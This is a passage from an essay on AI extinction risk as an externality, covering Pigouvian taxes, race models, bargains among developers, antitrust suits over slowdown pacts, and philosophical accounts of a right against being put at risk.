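The very fast schedule is best for the company. Compared with the fast schedule, it raises the company's profit by $100 billion and its expected loss by $70 billion, while raising the expected loss to everyone by $400 trillion.

These sums leave out people who have not been born, and counting them as Häggström does would make the loss more than a million times larger.

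It is also doubtful whether money can measure this loss. The price of a life is estimated from what people accept for taking a small risk that they expect to survive. At $1.25 million per life, a 1% risk is priced at $12,500 per person. Many people might take that offer, but it doesn't follow that they would accept $1.25 million to die. Extinction would also leave nobody to compensate, and it would end things that people value together, such as languages and families, which a sum of separate deaths leaves out. Pigou noticed that some harms are hard to measure with what he called "the measuring rod of money", but he set the difficulty aside. For anyone who thinks human survival matters, though, these omissions mostly mean that the true loss is larger and that the company bears a smaller share of it.

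### Developers would die too

AI developers are exposed to the extinction risk they create, unlike a factory owner who lives upwind of his own smoke. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer selling an AI system that may harm all N households in a population, including those that don't buy it. It compares a developer who is immune to the harm with one who suffers as much as a single household. The second developer releases the system if the price a buyer will pay exceeds the expected harm to itself. A planner acting for society would require the price to exceed the expected harm to the developer and all N households together. If N is eight billion people, the developer's own share of the harm is so small that bearing it makes very little difference.

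The same is true of the dollar calculation. Suppose a hundred people run the company and each values their own life at $1 billion, 800 times the price used for everyone else. That adds $100 billion to the $1.75 trillion the company could lose, an increase of less than 6%.

A stronger version of the objection is that an executive can't use money if she dies, so she may be weighing her own death against her hopes of a longer and richer life, and most other people face much the same trade. Someone who gets an ordinary person's share of both the gains and the loss has an s/a of 1, so her choice is not distorted. On this view, developers press ahead because they are more optimistic than their critics or care more about the benefits, and the externality explains little of their decision.

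AI executives would lose no more than anyone else in an extinction, but they stand to gain far more from building AI, including fortunes, power and a place in history. They would lose much of that if a rival got there first. This gives them reason to accept a higher risk of extinction than other people would. Unlike Pigou's factory owner, though, they are restrained by the fear of their own deaths.

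### Benefits that developers do not capture

Externalities can also be positive. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important of the services that benefit people who never pay for them. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the value of new technology American innovators kept between 1948 and 2001. He compared profit margins with productivity growth and found that innovators kept about 7% of the gains at first. He assumed that this share then shrank by about 20% a year as competitors caught up. On that assumption, innovators kept around 2.2% of an innovation's value to society over its lifetime, with estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%. Nearly all the rest went to consumers.

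AI seems to be following the same pattern so far. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen payment between $1 and $500. Users wanted $124.50 on average, although half would have accepted about $11. Scaled up to all adult users, the average implies benefits of $172 billion a year in the United States beyond what people pay. An update by Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. By comparison, worldwide consumer spending on these tools in 2025 was forecast to be $14.2 billion. The benefit estimates are based on survey answers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they have not counted the harms AI does to others.

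A developer can greatly underweight extinction even when it gives the public so much of the gains from its new system that it might think it gives far more than it takes. If it keeps 2.2% of those gains, as Nordhaus's innovators did, it still bears only one part in 5,700 of the loss, or about 0.0175%. The ratio of its share of the loss to its share of the gains, s/a, is then about 1/126, so the company behaves as if extinction were 1/126 as bad as it is. If its acceptable-risk threshold would be 2% counting everyone's gains and losses, the threshold rises to 72% when it counts only its own.

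In the example of the four schedules, if profits were 2.2% of everyone's combined gains, those gains would be $3.6 trillion on the very slow schedule and $13.6 trillion on the very fast one. Only the very slow schedule's gains would exceed its costs.

The gains could be much larger than that. If a life with 40 years left is worth $1.25 million, each year is worth $31,250, and ten extra years for eight billion people would be worth $2,500 trillion. At those values, society as a whole could accept a risk of up to 20%. The dollar calculation therefore cannot show that a 1% risk is too high, only that the company's own profit and loss are a very poor guide to whether it is.

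Benefits that developers aren't paid for don't cancel risks they don't pay for, even when the two are equally large. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that if AI development benefits outsiders, governments should reward those benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes. Not charging developers for their risks is a poorly targeted subsidy, because careless developers receive it as well as useful ones. Suppose a developer could produce the same medicines with half the risk by spending another year on testing. A prize for the medicines and a charge for the risk would give it a reason to spend that year. Without either, it may do too little medical research and too little testing.

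It also matters how the gains and risks are distributed. A dying patient might accept a 1% risk for the chance of a cure. Her healthy neighbour has less to gain and just as much to lose, and curing her does not compensate him. Society's formula obscures this difference by adding everyone's gains and losses into one total. Weil (2024) writes in *The limits of liability* that developers and their customers get most of the benefits, while most of the risk falls on third parties who have no choice about it. This fits Nordhaus's finding, since the gains that innovators don't capture go to customers.

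A little concern for others changes the calculation more than one might expect. If the company gives strangers' gains and losses 1% of the weight it gives its own, s/a rises from 1/126 to about 1/3, and its threshold falls from 72% to 6%. So the externality, which is very large for a purely selfish company, is much smaller for one that cares slightly about others, at least while that company has no competitors.

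### What a race adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first well-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger can grow with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. It can also grow when the teams know more about one another.

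*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a simple reason why even a terrible outcome may fail to slow the race. Two rivals compete for a prize worth V that goes entirely to whoever deploys first. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

- first: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- second: −(1 − π) × D.

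A rival faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whichever of the two deploys first, so that loss doesn't affect its choice. Deploying first is better whenever π × V is greater than I, where π is the chance of safety, V is the value of the prize and I is the amount deployment takes off the payoff. This holds however large D, the harm from a catastrophe, is. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 500 and the chance of safety is even. The first to deploy then expects to lose 210 and the other expects to lose 250. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy first than let the other do so. A planner who cared about both rivals would count the catastrophe twice and put their combined loss at 460, but would still leave out the harm to everyone outside the race.

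A company with no rival takes its own ruin into account when deciding whether to deploy, but a company in a race considers only the danger it adds to what its rival would create anyway. This can undo the effect of a little altruism, because a developer who cares about strangers but expects the rival to deploy regardless may see no way to protect them by waiting.

The result depends heavily on that expectation. Suppose that if one rival waits, there is some chance that the other will too and nobody deploys. With the numbers above, waiting becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds 16%. If the catastrophe means a loss of 5,000 instead of 500, the threshold falls to 1.6%. So a worse catastrophe does discourage racing, as long as there is some chance that the other rival will also wait.

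*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) examines this possibility with two firms that continually choose a speed between a complete pause and full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Firms have more reason to slow down when the hazard is greater, safety research advances faster, or they are more patient. But racing can remain an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology can at full speed.

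*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: impatience for future profits, the hazard that developers create for one another, and the contest for the prize. This is useful because the parts need different remedies. Sharing the prize would weaken the contest, but it would not hold a developer responsible for the danger to others. The paper's review of earlier work adds that developers find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

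If two firms slow down in these models, they do it to protect their own profits, and the pace they settle on may still be too fast for everyone else.

### What a corrective tax would need

Under Pigou's remedy, the government would charge the developer for the part of the expected loss that falls on others, either before or after the harm. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax on actual damage can fail even when the harm is survivable. A developer that is more optimistic than the public expects a smaller bill than it should, or no bill at all if it is sure its system is harmless, and so releases too much.

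A tax set in advance from the regulator's own estimate of the harm avoids that problem, but to set the right rate, the regulator must know what the developer really believes. An optimistic developer underestimates the danger to itself and expects too much good news from testing, so the regulator has to tax it more than a pessimistic one. Any developer can then lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than it is. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer compulsory trials on a limited number of users, followed by a decision on wider release. Where a release cannot be undone, their policy is for the regulator to permit or forbid it based on its best estimate.

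The regulator would also have to know how much each developer adds to the danger. Weil contrasts this with a carbon tax, since scientists can estimate fairly well how another tonne of carbon dioxide affects the climate, but nobody can estimate with similar confidence how another training run affects the chance of catastrophe. He prefers liability, with punitive damages after near misses. A developer's contribution also depends on its rivals. If a careful company displaces a reckless one, it may lower the total risk, and by Pigou's logic it should then receive a subsidy.

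Even at $1.25 million per life, the tax on an added risk of 1% would be close to $100 trillion, about 57 times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. The company's entire value would cover the tax on an added risk of only 0.0175%. Above that, the tax would work as a ban, so the regulator would need to measure the risk very precisely to set a bill the company could pay. An error of a hundredth of a percentage point would change the bill by $1 trillion, but Shane Legg's estimate of extinction risk ranged from 5% to 50%.

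## Why a bargain among developers leaves everyone else out

A government that cannot work out the right tax might instead let the people involved settle the matter themselves. Ronald Coase's 1960 paper is the classic account of when this works. In his main example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and eat the crops. Say that one more steer would earn the rancher $50 and destroy $80 worth of crops. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he won't keep the steer, because he would lose $30 on it. If the law lets him do as he likes, the farmer can offer him between $50 and $80 to get rid of it, and both are better off. The rancher gives up the steer in either case, and the law only determines who pays.

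Economists call this the Coase theorem, although Coase himself thought costless bargaining was very unrealistic. The result holds only if the parties know who holds which right, bargaining costs little compared with what is at stake, and everyone who stands to gain or lose takes part.

The risk of extinction from AI meets none of these conditions. A negotiator who spent one minute with each of the eight billion people alive would need about 15,000 years. More than two billion of them are children, who cannot make binding contracts, and future generations cannot take part at all. Each adult would do best by letting others pay for a fund to slow AI down, because if the fund succeeds, it protects everyone, including people who gave nothing.

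Nobody has settled who holds the right, either. Developers might be free to impose the risk until somebody pays them to stop, or they might need everyone's agreement first. In the steer example, the answer affects only who ends up with the money, but with extinction it can change whether the project goes ahead. If developers hold the right, even $100 from every person alive would raise only $800 billion to buy them out, less than half of what Anthropic alone was worth after its first day of trading. If each person holds the right, a single refusal stops the project, whatever the developer offers.

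### A deal at 4%

Bargaining is much easier for the developers themselves, since there are only a few of them and they know one another. Suppose a bold developer is about to build at a pace that carries a 10% risk of extinction, the most it will accept, while a cautious rival would accept only 1%. Each loses more the further the risk is from the level it prefers. If r is the risk in percentage points, the bold developer's loss in millions of dollars is 10 × (10 − r)², and the cautious developer's is 20 × (r − 1)².

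The last column of the table adds everyone else. It assumes that each of eight billion people would accept a 0.1% risk and loses $1 × (r − 0.1)². This is a very low estimate of the loss. At a 4% risk, each person loses about $15, whereas valuing a life at $1.25 million would make the loss $50,000.

| Risk | Bold developer's loss | Cautious developer's loss | Both developers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
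| 10% | $0 | $1,620 million | $1,620 million | $784 billion |
| 7% | $90 million | $720 million | $810 million | $381 billion |
| 4% | $360 million | $180 million | $540 million | $122 billion |
| 1% | $810 million | $0 | $810 million | $6.5 billion |

The developers' combined loss is smallest at 4%. Moving from 10% to 4% costs the bold developer $360 million and saves the cautious one $1,440 million. If the cautious developer pays the bold one $900 million to slow down, each is $540 million better off.

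Everyone else is better off than at a 10% risk, but the risk is still 40 times what they would accept, and the developers give their $122 billion loss no weight in the deal. If everyone else could bargain on the same terms as the developers, the combined loss would be smallest at a risk of about 0.11%.

The same 4% can also come from a deal that raises the risk to outsiders instead of partly reducing it. Suppose the cautious developer controls chips that its rival needs, so it can hold the risk at 1%. Moving to 4% would be worth $450 million to the bold developer and would cost the cautious one $180 million. If the bold developer pays the cautious one $315 million to allow the move, each ends up $135 million better off, while the risk to everyone else quadruples. As Coase's reasoning predicts, the two developers reach the same level of risk whichever of them starts with the power to set it.

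The developers need not be trading for money. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2015 about "moral trade", in which people with different moral views make an exchange that improves things by each person's standards. For example, a vegetarian might start giving to the poor if a donor to poverty charities gives up meat. Similarly, a developer that cares most about future generations could offer computing power to one that cares most about curing the sick, in return for another year of testing. Moral trade is an appealing way to handle value pluralism because nobody has to decide whose values are right. But while the vegetarian and the donor give up their own money and meat, the developers would also be settling how much danger other people have to live with.

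### How to sell nuclear weapons

Leaving people out of a bargain does more than make the total inaccurate, as an economic model helps to show. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) models a seller whose customers fear one another. Its motivating example was Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Keeping a working arsenal would have cost an estimated $5 billion a year, and several other countries were interested in buying weapons or nuclear material. Ukraine agreed to disarm instead. It received hundreds of millions of dollars in American aid, and Russia was believed to have cancelled about $900 million of its debts.

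Suppose there are two buyers. Each values the weapon at 10 and would lose 30 if the other got it. A buyer might therefore pay up to 40, made up of 10 for having the weapon and 30 for keeping it from the rival. But the seller can do better than 40 by announcing these rules:

- If both buyers take part, the seller keeps the weapon and each buyer pays just under 30.
- If only one takes part, that buyer gets the weapon for just under 10.
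- If neither takes part, the seller keeps the weapon and nobody pays.

If a buyer expects the other to take part, she will lose 30 by refusing and slightly less than 30 by taking part. If she expects the other to refuse, she can take part and get the weapon at a small profit. So both buyers take part whatever they expect, and the seller collects almost 60 without selling anything. The buyers would both be better off if they both refused, but then either could gain by taking part.

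Now add a bystander who would lose 1,000 if either buyer got the weapon, but who takes no part in the bargaining and so has no effect on the payments. The seller still collects 60 and keeps the weapon. The bystander is safe, but only because the harm the buyers fear from each other is greater than the value they put on the weapon. If each buyer valued it at 40 instead of 10, the seller would do best by selling it for just under 70. The seller and the buyers would together gain 10, and the bystander would lose 1,000.

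Including the bystander in the bargain would prevent the sale but wouldn't help her much. The seller could threaten to sell unless she paid too, and would charge her just under 1,000, leaving her about as badly off as the sale would have. So including outsiders isn't enough if the seller starts with the right to endanger them, because they then have to buy their own safety.

A bargain can turn out badly even for those taking part if the buyers know more than the seller about how dangerous each buyer is. Jehiel and colleagues show that the seller then acts on the average danger and may sell to an unusually dangerous buyer, although the sale does the participants more harm than good.

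The model assumes that buyers cannot "escape to the moon", so nobody can avoid the harm by staying out. A companion paper, *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996), finds that staying out can still be a buyer's best strategy, because her presence may frighten a rival into bidding more. An AI company founded to be careful may have this effect on its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks the example Anthropic sets is worth it. But a company that withdrew for this reason would still be exposed to whatever the winner built, as would people who were never in the race.

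The companion paper also considers whether the buyers could protect themselves by an agreement. In all the interesting cases, some group can do better by breaking away, even if everyone can talk freely and make side payments. The result covers only one simple market, but it gives outsiders a reason not to rely on a pact they cannot enforce.

AI differs from the auction because no single seller controls the technology. Paying one developer not to build achieves little if several others can. A developer would also struggle to commit as firmly as Ukraine did by dismantling its weapons, since a company that stops this year can usually start again the next.

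### What developers have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do) before it did. The promise would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had issued new principles that April, and Euronews (2026) reported that these do not mention stepping aside. OpenAI's *our principles* describes the company as "a much larger force in the world than it was a few years ago" and promises openness about any changes to its principles. The omission doesn't formally cancel the earlier promise, but a rival would be unwise to count on it.

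Even if OpenAI kept the promise, OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival's values were good enough. The two companies might then go more slowly, because neither would fear losing to the other. But they would still be building AGI, and nobody outside them would have agreed to the risk.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its members share safety research and information about threats, but they have not used it to agree on a maximum level of risk or a limit on the speed of AI development.

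In July 2026, 1,386 people working at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down together. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

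The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump at the White House later that month did not go as far. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

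Anthropic then acted alone. In November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. As quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

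The delay may set Anthropic back and still do little for anyone else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), who published the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if it applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, postponing the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

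Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would lose little time because they could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it isn't independent confirmation. But all of these estimates fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei spoke of gaining in his September essay. Olle Häggström had already compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85 after reading the new offer.

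A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought Anthropic deserved more credit because it was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. If that work succeeds, it could lower the risk without delaying anything, and an estimate measured in days would not count that reduction.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to slow down together might break competition law, though a company that slows down alone does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely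 almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies could reply that racing is dangerous and their agreement protects the public, but American courts have been unreceptive to that kind of defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress, which can exempt an industry from antitrust law. Agreements on narrow safety standards have a better chance in court. In November,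 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether agreements to slow down need special protection.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose an exemption for AI companies and call the request for one "a ruse". They prefer structured safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable even if the executives are sincere, because companies that agree to release improvements more slowly can save money on research and keep charging for older models. The same pact could therefore reduce the danger and raise the companies' profits.

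The lawsuit also shows how poorly antitrust law serves people exposed to the risk. Its plaintiffs are customers who say that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. Someone who has never bought an AI product and thinks the companies agreed to slow down too little has no comparable claim under the Sherman Act, because the Act protects competition. A court could therefore strike down the pact for slowing AI too much, but not for failing to make it safe enough. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies trying to slow the industry by asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation.

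### Why less risk is not permission

Despite these faults, outsiders have good reason to want developers to make agreements. In the earlier example, cutting the risk from 10% to 4% reduces the expected number of deaths by 480 million. Chief executives can also act sooner than legislatures, and a slower pace would give the public time to decide what it wants. Amodei makes this argument, writing that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". He also argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI, and rejects the comparison to a throw of dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a pact that gives developers time to work more carefully could save many lives, and refusing to support it because it is imperfect would be a serious mistake.

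A pact among developers still does not give anyone the authority to impose the risk that remains. Suppose two companies store explosives beside a town and agree to halve the amount. The residents should be glad, and the agreement may also settle the companies' dispute, because the one that wanted a smaller store has accepted what is left and perhaps taken money for it. But the residents have not accepted what is left, and any objection they had to the full store still applies to half of it.

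How far a private agreement reduces the risk is a separate question from whether anyone has authorised the risk that remains. A developer with no right to impose any of the risk still has a strong reason to make the deal, because it does less harm, in expectation, at 4% than at 10%. It may also have a duty to go lower, or to stop. A defender of the pact might reply that demanding everyone's agreement is pointless because nobody could ever collect it. Even so, it doesn't follow that a developer that brings the risk down to 4% has done all that anyone can ask.

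A pact among developers could be mistaken for permission to impose the risk. Once the leading companies have agreed to accept a 4% risk, they can present it as the responsible industry standard and treat a legislature that wants 0.1% as extreme. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei, who proposed the slowdown, runs the company that is winning the race. Amodei also wants a law that lets the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland expects that power to be difficult to use well, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest.

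Developers could write a pact that reduces the danger. It could require them to publish the level of risk they have agreed on and how they estimated it, let independent evaluators check their compliance, and accept any stricter limit a public authority later sets. Companies that wanted only to reduce the risk would lose little by signing, but those that hoped to keep the decision for themselves would probably refuse the last term.

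## The right not to be put at risk

People who live beside a store of explosives can object to it even if it never blows up. But in that case they are physically unharmed, so it is not obvious how the owner could have violated their rights. Nozick (1974) gave this problem its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He thinks of rights as boundaries around each person that nobody may cross without that person's consent. Killing someone clearly crosses a boundary, and Nozick asks how likely an action must be to kill someone before it crosses one too.

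Two cases help to compare the answers. In the first, a careful driver's trip to work has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone else. In the second, a company trains an AI system that its own developers think has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The driver's figure is invented, while the company's is similar to what some insiders have said about AI as a whole, although here one company's decision creates the entire risk.

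### Nozick's three options

Nozick considers a cutoff based on expected harm, the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity. An act would violate someone's rights once its expected harm to that person reached a fixed amount. He can't find a principled place to put it. In the tradition he is defending, stealing a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so there is no smallest harm that could serve as the limit. Without a cutoff, he sees three ways to treat a risky act:

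1. Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if nobody gets hurt.
2. Allow it, provided the person who does it compensates anyone it actually harms.
3. Allow it, provided that person compensates everyone exposed to the risk, harmed or not.

Nozick gives several reasons against relying on compensation, though it sounds like the more liberal policy. People dread some injuries even when they know they will be paid in full. A man who thinks $2,000 a fair price for a broken arm might still spend a miserable month if a stranger said he might break the man's arm and would pay if he did. The stranger could pay for the arm, but nobody would compensate the other people who feared the same injury and escaped it. Full compensation also gives the person who crosses the boundary the whole benefit of the exchange, because the victim gets only enough to be no worse off. In a negotiation, she might have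 held out for more.

Death is the hardest case to compensate, because the victim can't spend the money. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to a payment on their death to a firm that buys many such rights, and spend the proceeds while they are alive. If the payment were $1.25 million and the chance of death 10%, the right would be worth up to $125,000. That might work for a dangerous chemical plant. After an extinction, there would be nobody to pay, nobody to collect and no court to enforce the debt, so no firm would buy the right. A developer allowed to go ahead on condition that it compensates its victims afterwards would therefore never have to pay for causing an extinction.

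Paying everyone in advance avoids that difficulty, but at $125,000 each the bill would be far beyond any company's means. That leaves prohibition.

A company might reply that if the public wants it to stop, the public should pay for what it loses. Nozick thinks people sometimes owe compensation for a ban. If a society that depends on cars forbids an epileptic to drive, it should make up for the disadvantage, because driving is a normal and important part of life and the driver might never have hurt anyone. But Nozick says residents owe nothing to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but very dangerous process, if the manufacturer has other ways to earn a living. An AI company is much more like the manufacturer. It would lose its most profitable project but could still sell the models it already has.

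### The paralysis problem

If this reasoning shows that the company acts wrongly, it seems to show the same of the driver and nearly everyone else. Even making toast carries a minute risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. A right against all risk would therefore forbid ordinary life, which is known as the paralysis problem. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) writes that if everyone could insist on such a right, you could veto my driving in your town, I could veto your heating your house with coal, and we would end up with a society of stalemates.

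People seem to have a right not to be put at risk, as well as a right not to be harmed. Smith (2024) supports this with a case in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, in which A plays Russian roulette on B while B is asleep, and the chamber turns out to be empty. B suffers no injury or fear, but A has still wronged him, and no amount of fun for A could justify it. The AI case is uncomfortably close, since a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers carries the same 10% risk.

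Another response keeps the right against every risk but denies that it is absolute. If I fall ill and the only medicine within reach is yours, I infringe your rights by taking it without asking, but I am still permitted to take it. The philosopher David McCarthy thinks that everyday risks are like this. On his view, the driver infringes the rights of everyone on her route, but her reasons for driving are good enough to justify it. Smith objects that a right isn't worth much if wanting toast is enough to override it. The right would also give little protection in the AI case. The company would infringe eight billion people's rights, but the dispute would still be over whether its reasons were good enough.

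Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines a version of the right in which every infringement creates a duty to compensate. He concludes that it has serious practical problems of its own. A driver, for example, would owe a tiny sum to each person she passed.

### A limit on probability

The obvious fix is a threshold, which would give people a right against high risks of harm but not against low ones. Smith's illustrative limit of one in 500,000 would easily allow the drive to work but forbid the AI system, whose risk is 50,000 times the limit.

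Holm objects that nobody has adequately explained where the limit should be, and he thinks the paralysis problem looks fatal to a right against risk until somebody does. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it matters less for a 10% risk of death, because every limit that anyone would seriously defend is far below that. It matters a great deal for a developer who puts the risk at one in 10,000, because some reasonable limits would allow that risk and others would not.

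Smith describes two further problems that no choice of limit would solve. Suppose A picks one revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at B. The risk of one in 600,000 is under the limit, so A has apparently not violated B's rights, which seems absurd.

McCarthy raises the other problem, which is about spreading a risk across many people. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he pours it into a pond he shares with one neighbour, she has a one-in-1,000 chance of harm. If he pours it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between those figures would favour the river, because nobody's risk there is high enough to count. But the chance that somebody gets hurt is about 63% for the river and 0.1% for the pond.

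A large population doesn't dilute extinction risk in this way, because each person faces the full 10%. But the risk can build up over many decisions, as in Häggström's warning about accepting a 2% risk with every new model. If the limit applies to single acts, a company or an industry could respect it at every step and still reach 10% in total. More generally, Nozick noticed that many acts may each be harmless enough to allow while their combined effect is not, and that without some central authority it is hard to say which of them should stop.

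### How abnormal the harm would be

In a footnote, Nozick wondered whether it was a mistake to look for a line on the scale of probability, and whether the answer might lie in considerations "perpendicular" to it. One might be intention, since a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper means to put him at risk and a man who makes toast doesn't. Smith replies with a case in which a man's toaster is broken and a stranger offers him a slice of toast if he will fire one of the 100,000 revolvers at B. The man wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger B, but his act is hardly any better than the roulette player's. So wanting cures or profits and regretting the danger is not much of a defence for developers, although what they hope to gain is far more valuable than toast.

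Smith proposes judging a risk by how abnormal the harm would be. In his sense, an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need explaining by something beyond the act itself. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, people would look for a further explanation. There might have been faulty wiring or a gas leak, and perhaps nobody was home to put out the fire. If B died because A had fired one of the revolvers, no further explanation would be needed, since the bullet had to be somewhere and it was as normal for it to be in that chamber as in any other. Smith calls this kind of risk "normic" and says that people have a right against a high normic risk of harm, however low the probability.

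The driver does well on this test, because when a careful driver kills a cyclist, investigators look for an explanation such as ice, failed brakes or a moment's inattention. But if every road death is abnormal, then on Smith's account a normal year is one in which nobody dies on the roads. This is a difficulty for the account, because such a year in a large country would also need explaining.

Whether the AI system passes depends on why its makers put the risk at 10%. They might understand the system well and think that it could kill people only if several independent safeguards all failed for unrelated reasons. A catastrophe would then need a lot of explaining, even if the total chance of failure were 10%. Or they might say 10% because they don't know how to control what they are building. If the system then killed everyone, their lack of control would be enough to explain it. Evan Hubinger's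 remark that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence suggests that the second description is more accurate.

This makes Smith's test stricter than a probability threshold in one respect, because a developer that lowers its estimate from 10% to one in a million still fails if the training run could lead to the fatal outcome without anything unusual happening. The test could also be too lenient, because it might excuse a 10% risk of death that would come about only through an odd chain of events. Smith points out that the two rights are compatible, so people could have one right against highly probable harm and another against harm that would be a normal result. If they have both, a developer that imposes a 10% risk of death violates their rights whatever the mechanism.

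### Fair exchanges of risk

Hansson starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override this right. He then asks when they do, and reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

The rule that the benefits must outweigh the risk is too permissive, because it allows one person to endanger another for his own gain. Requiring each risk to benefit the person exposed is too strict, because a stranger driving to work does nothing for the pedestrian he passes. But the pedestrian may drive too, and each may gain more from the freedom to drive than he loses from the other's driving. Hansson extends this to exchanges of different risks. You may live near a factory that makes something I use, while I live near one that makes something you use. He then imagines a society in which a protected upper class lives off the dangerous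 work of a lower class that is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. To rule this out, he requires that the exposure be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

Driving roughly satisfies this rule, because non-drivers get deliveries and ambulances in return for the danger. But Nozick, discussing a similar proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, pointed out that a child killed on the road never gets the benefits an adult does.

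The AI company has a much harder case to make. People outside it have no matching permission to expose its staff to a 10% chance of death, so the company would have to offer them benefits in return. Each person would have to gain, and the gains would have to be fairly shared. If AI made everybody slightly better off and a few people immensely rich, the company would be in the position of Hansson's upper class. It would also have to justify the risk to each person separately, because Hansson rejects the usual method of adding up everyone's benefits and subtracting everyone's risks.

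He gives a separate reason for distrusting such totals when the stakes are this high. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will survive each year, because chance evens out over thousands of accidents. That is a good argument for choosing the option with the best expected result. It doesn't work for an event that could end human life, because there would be no later cases in which chance could even out.

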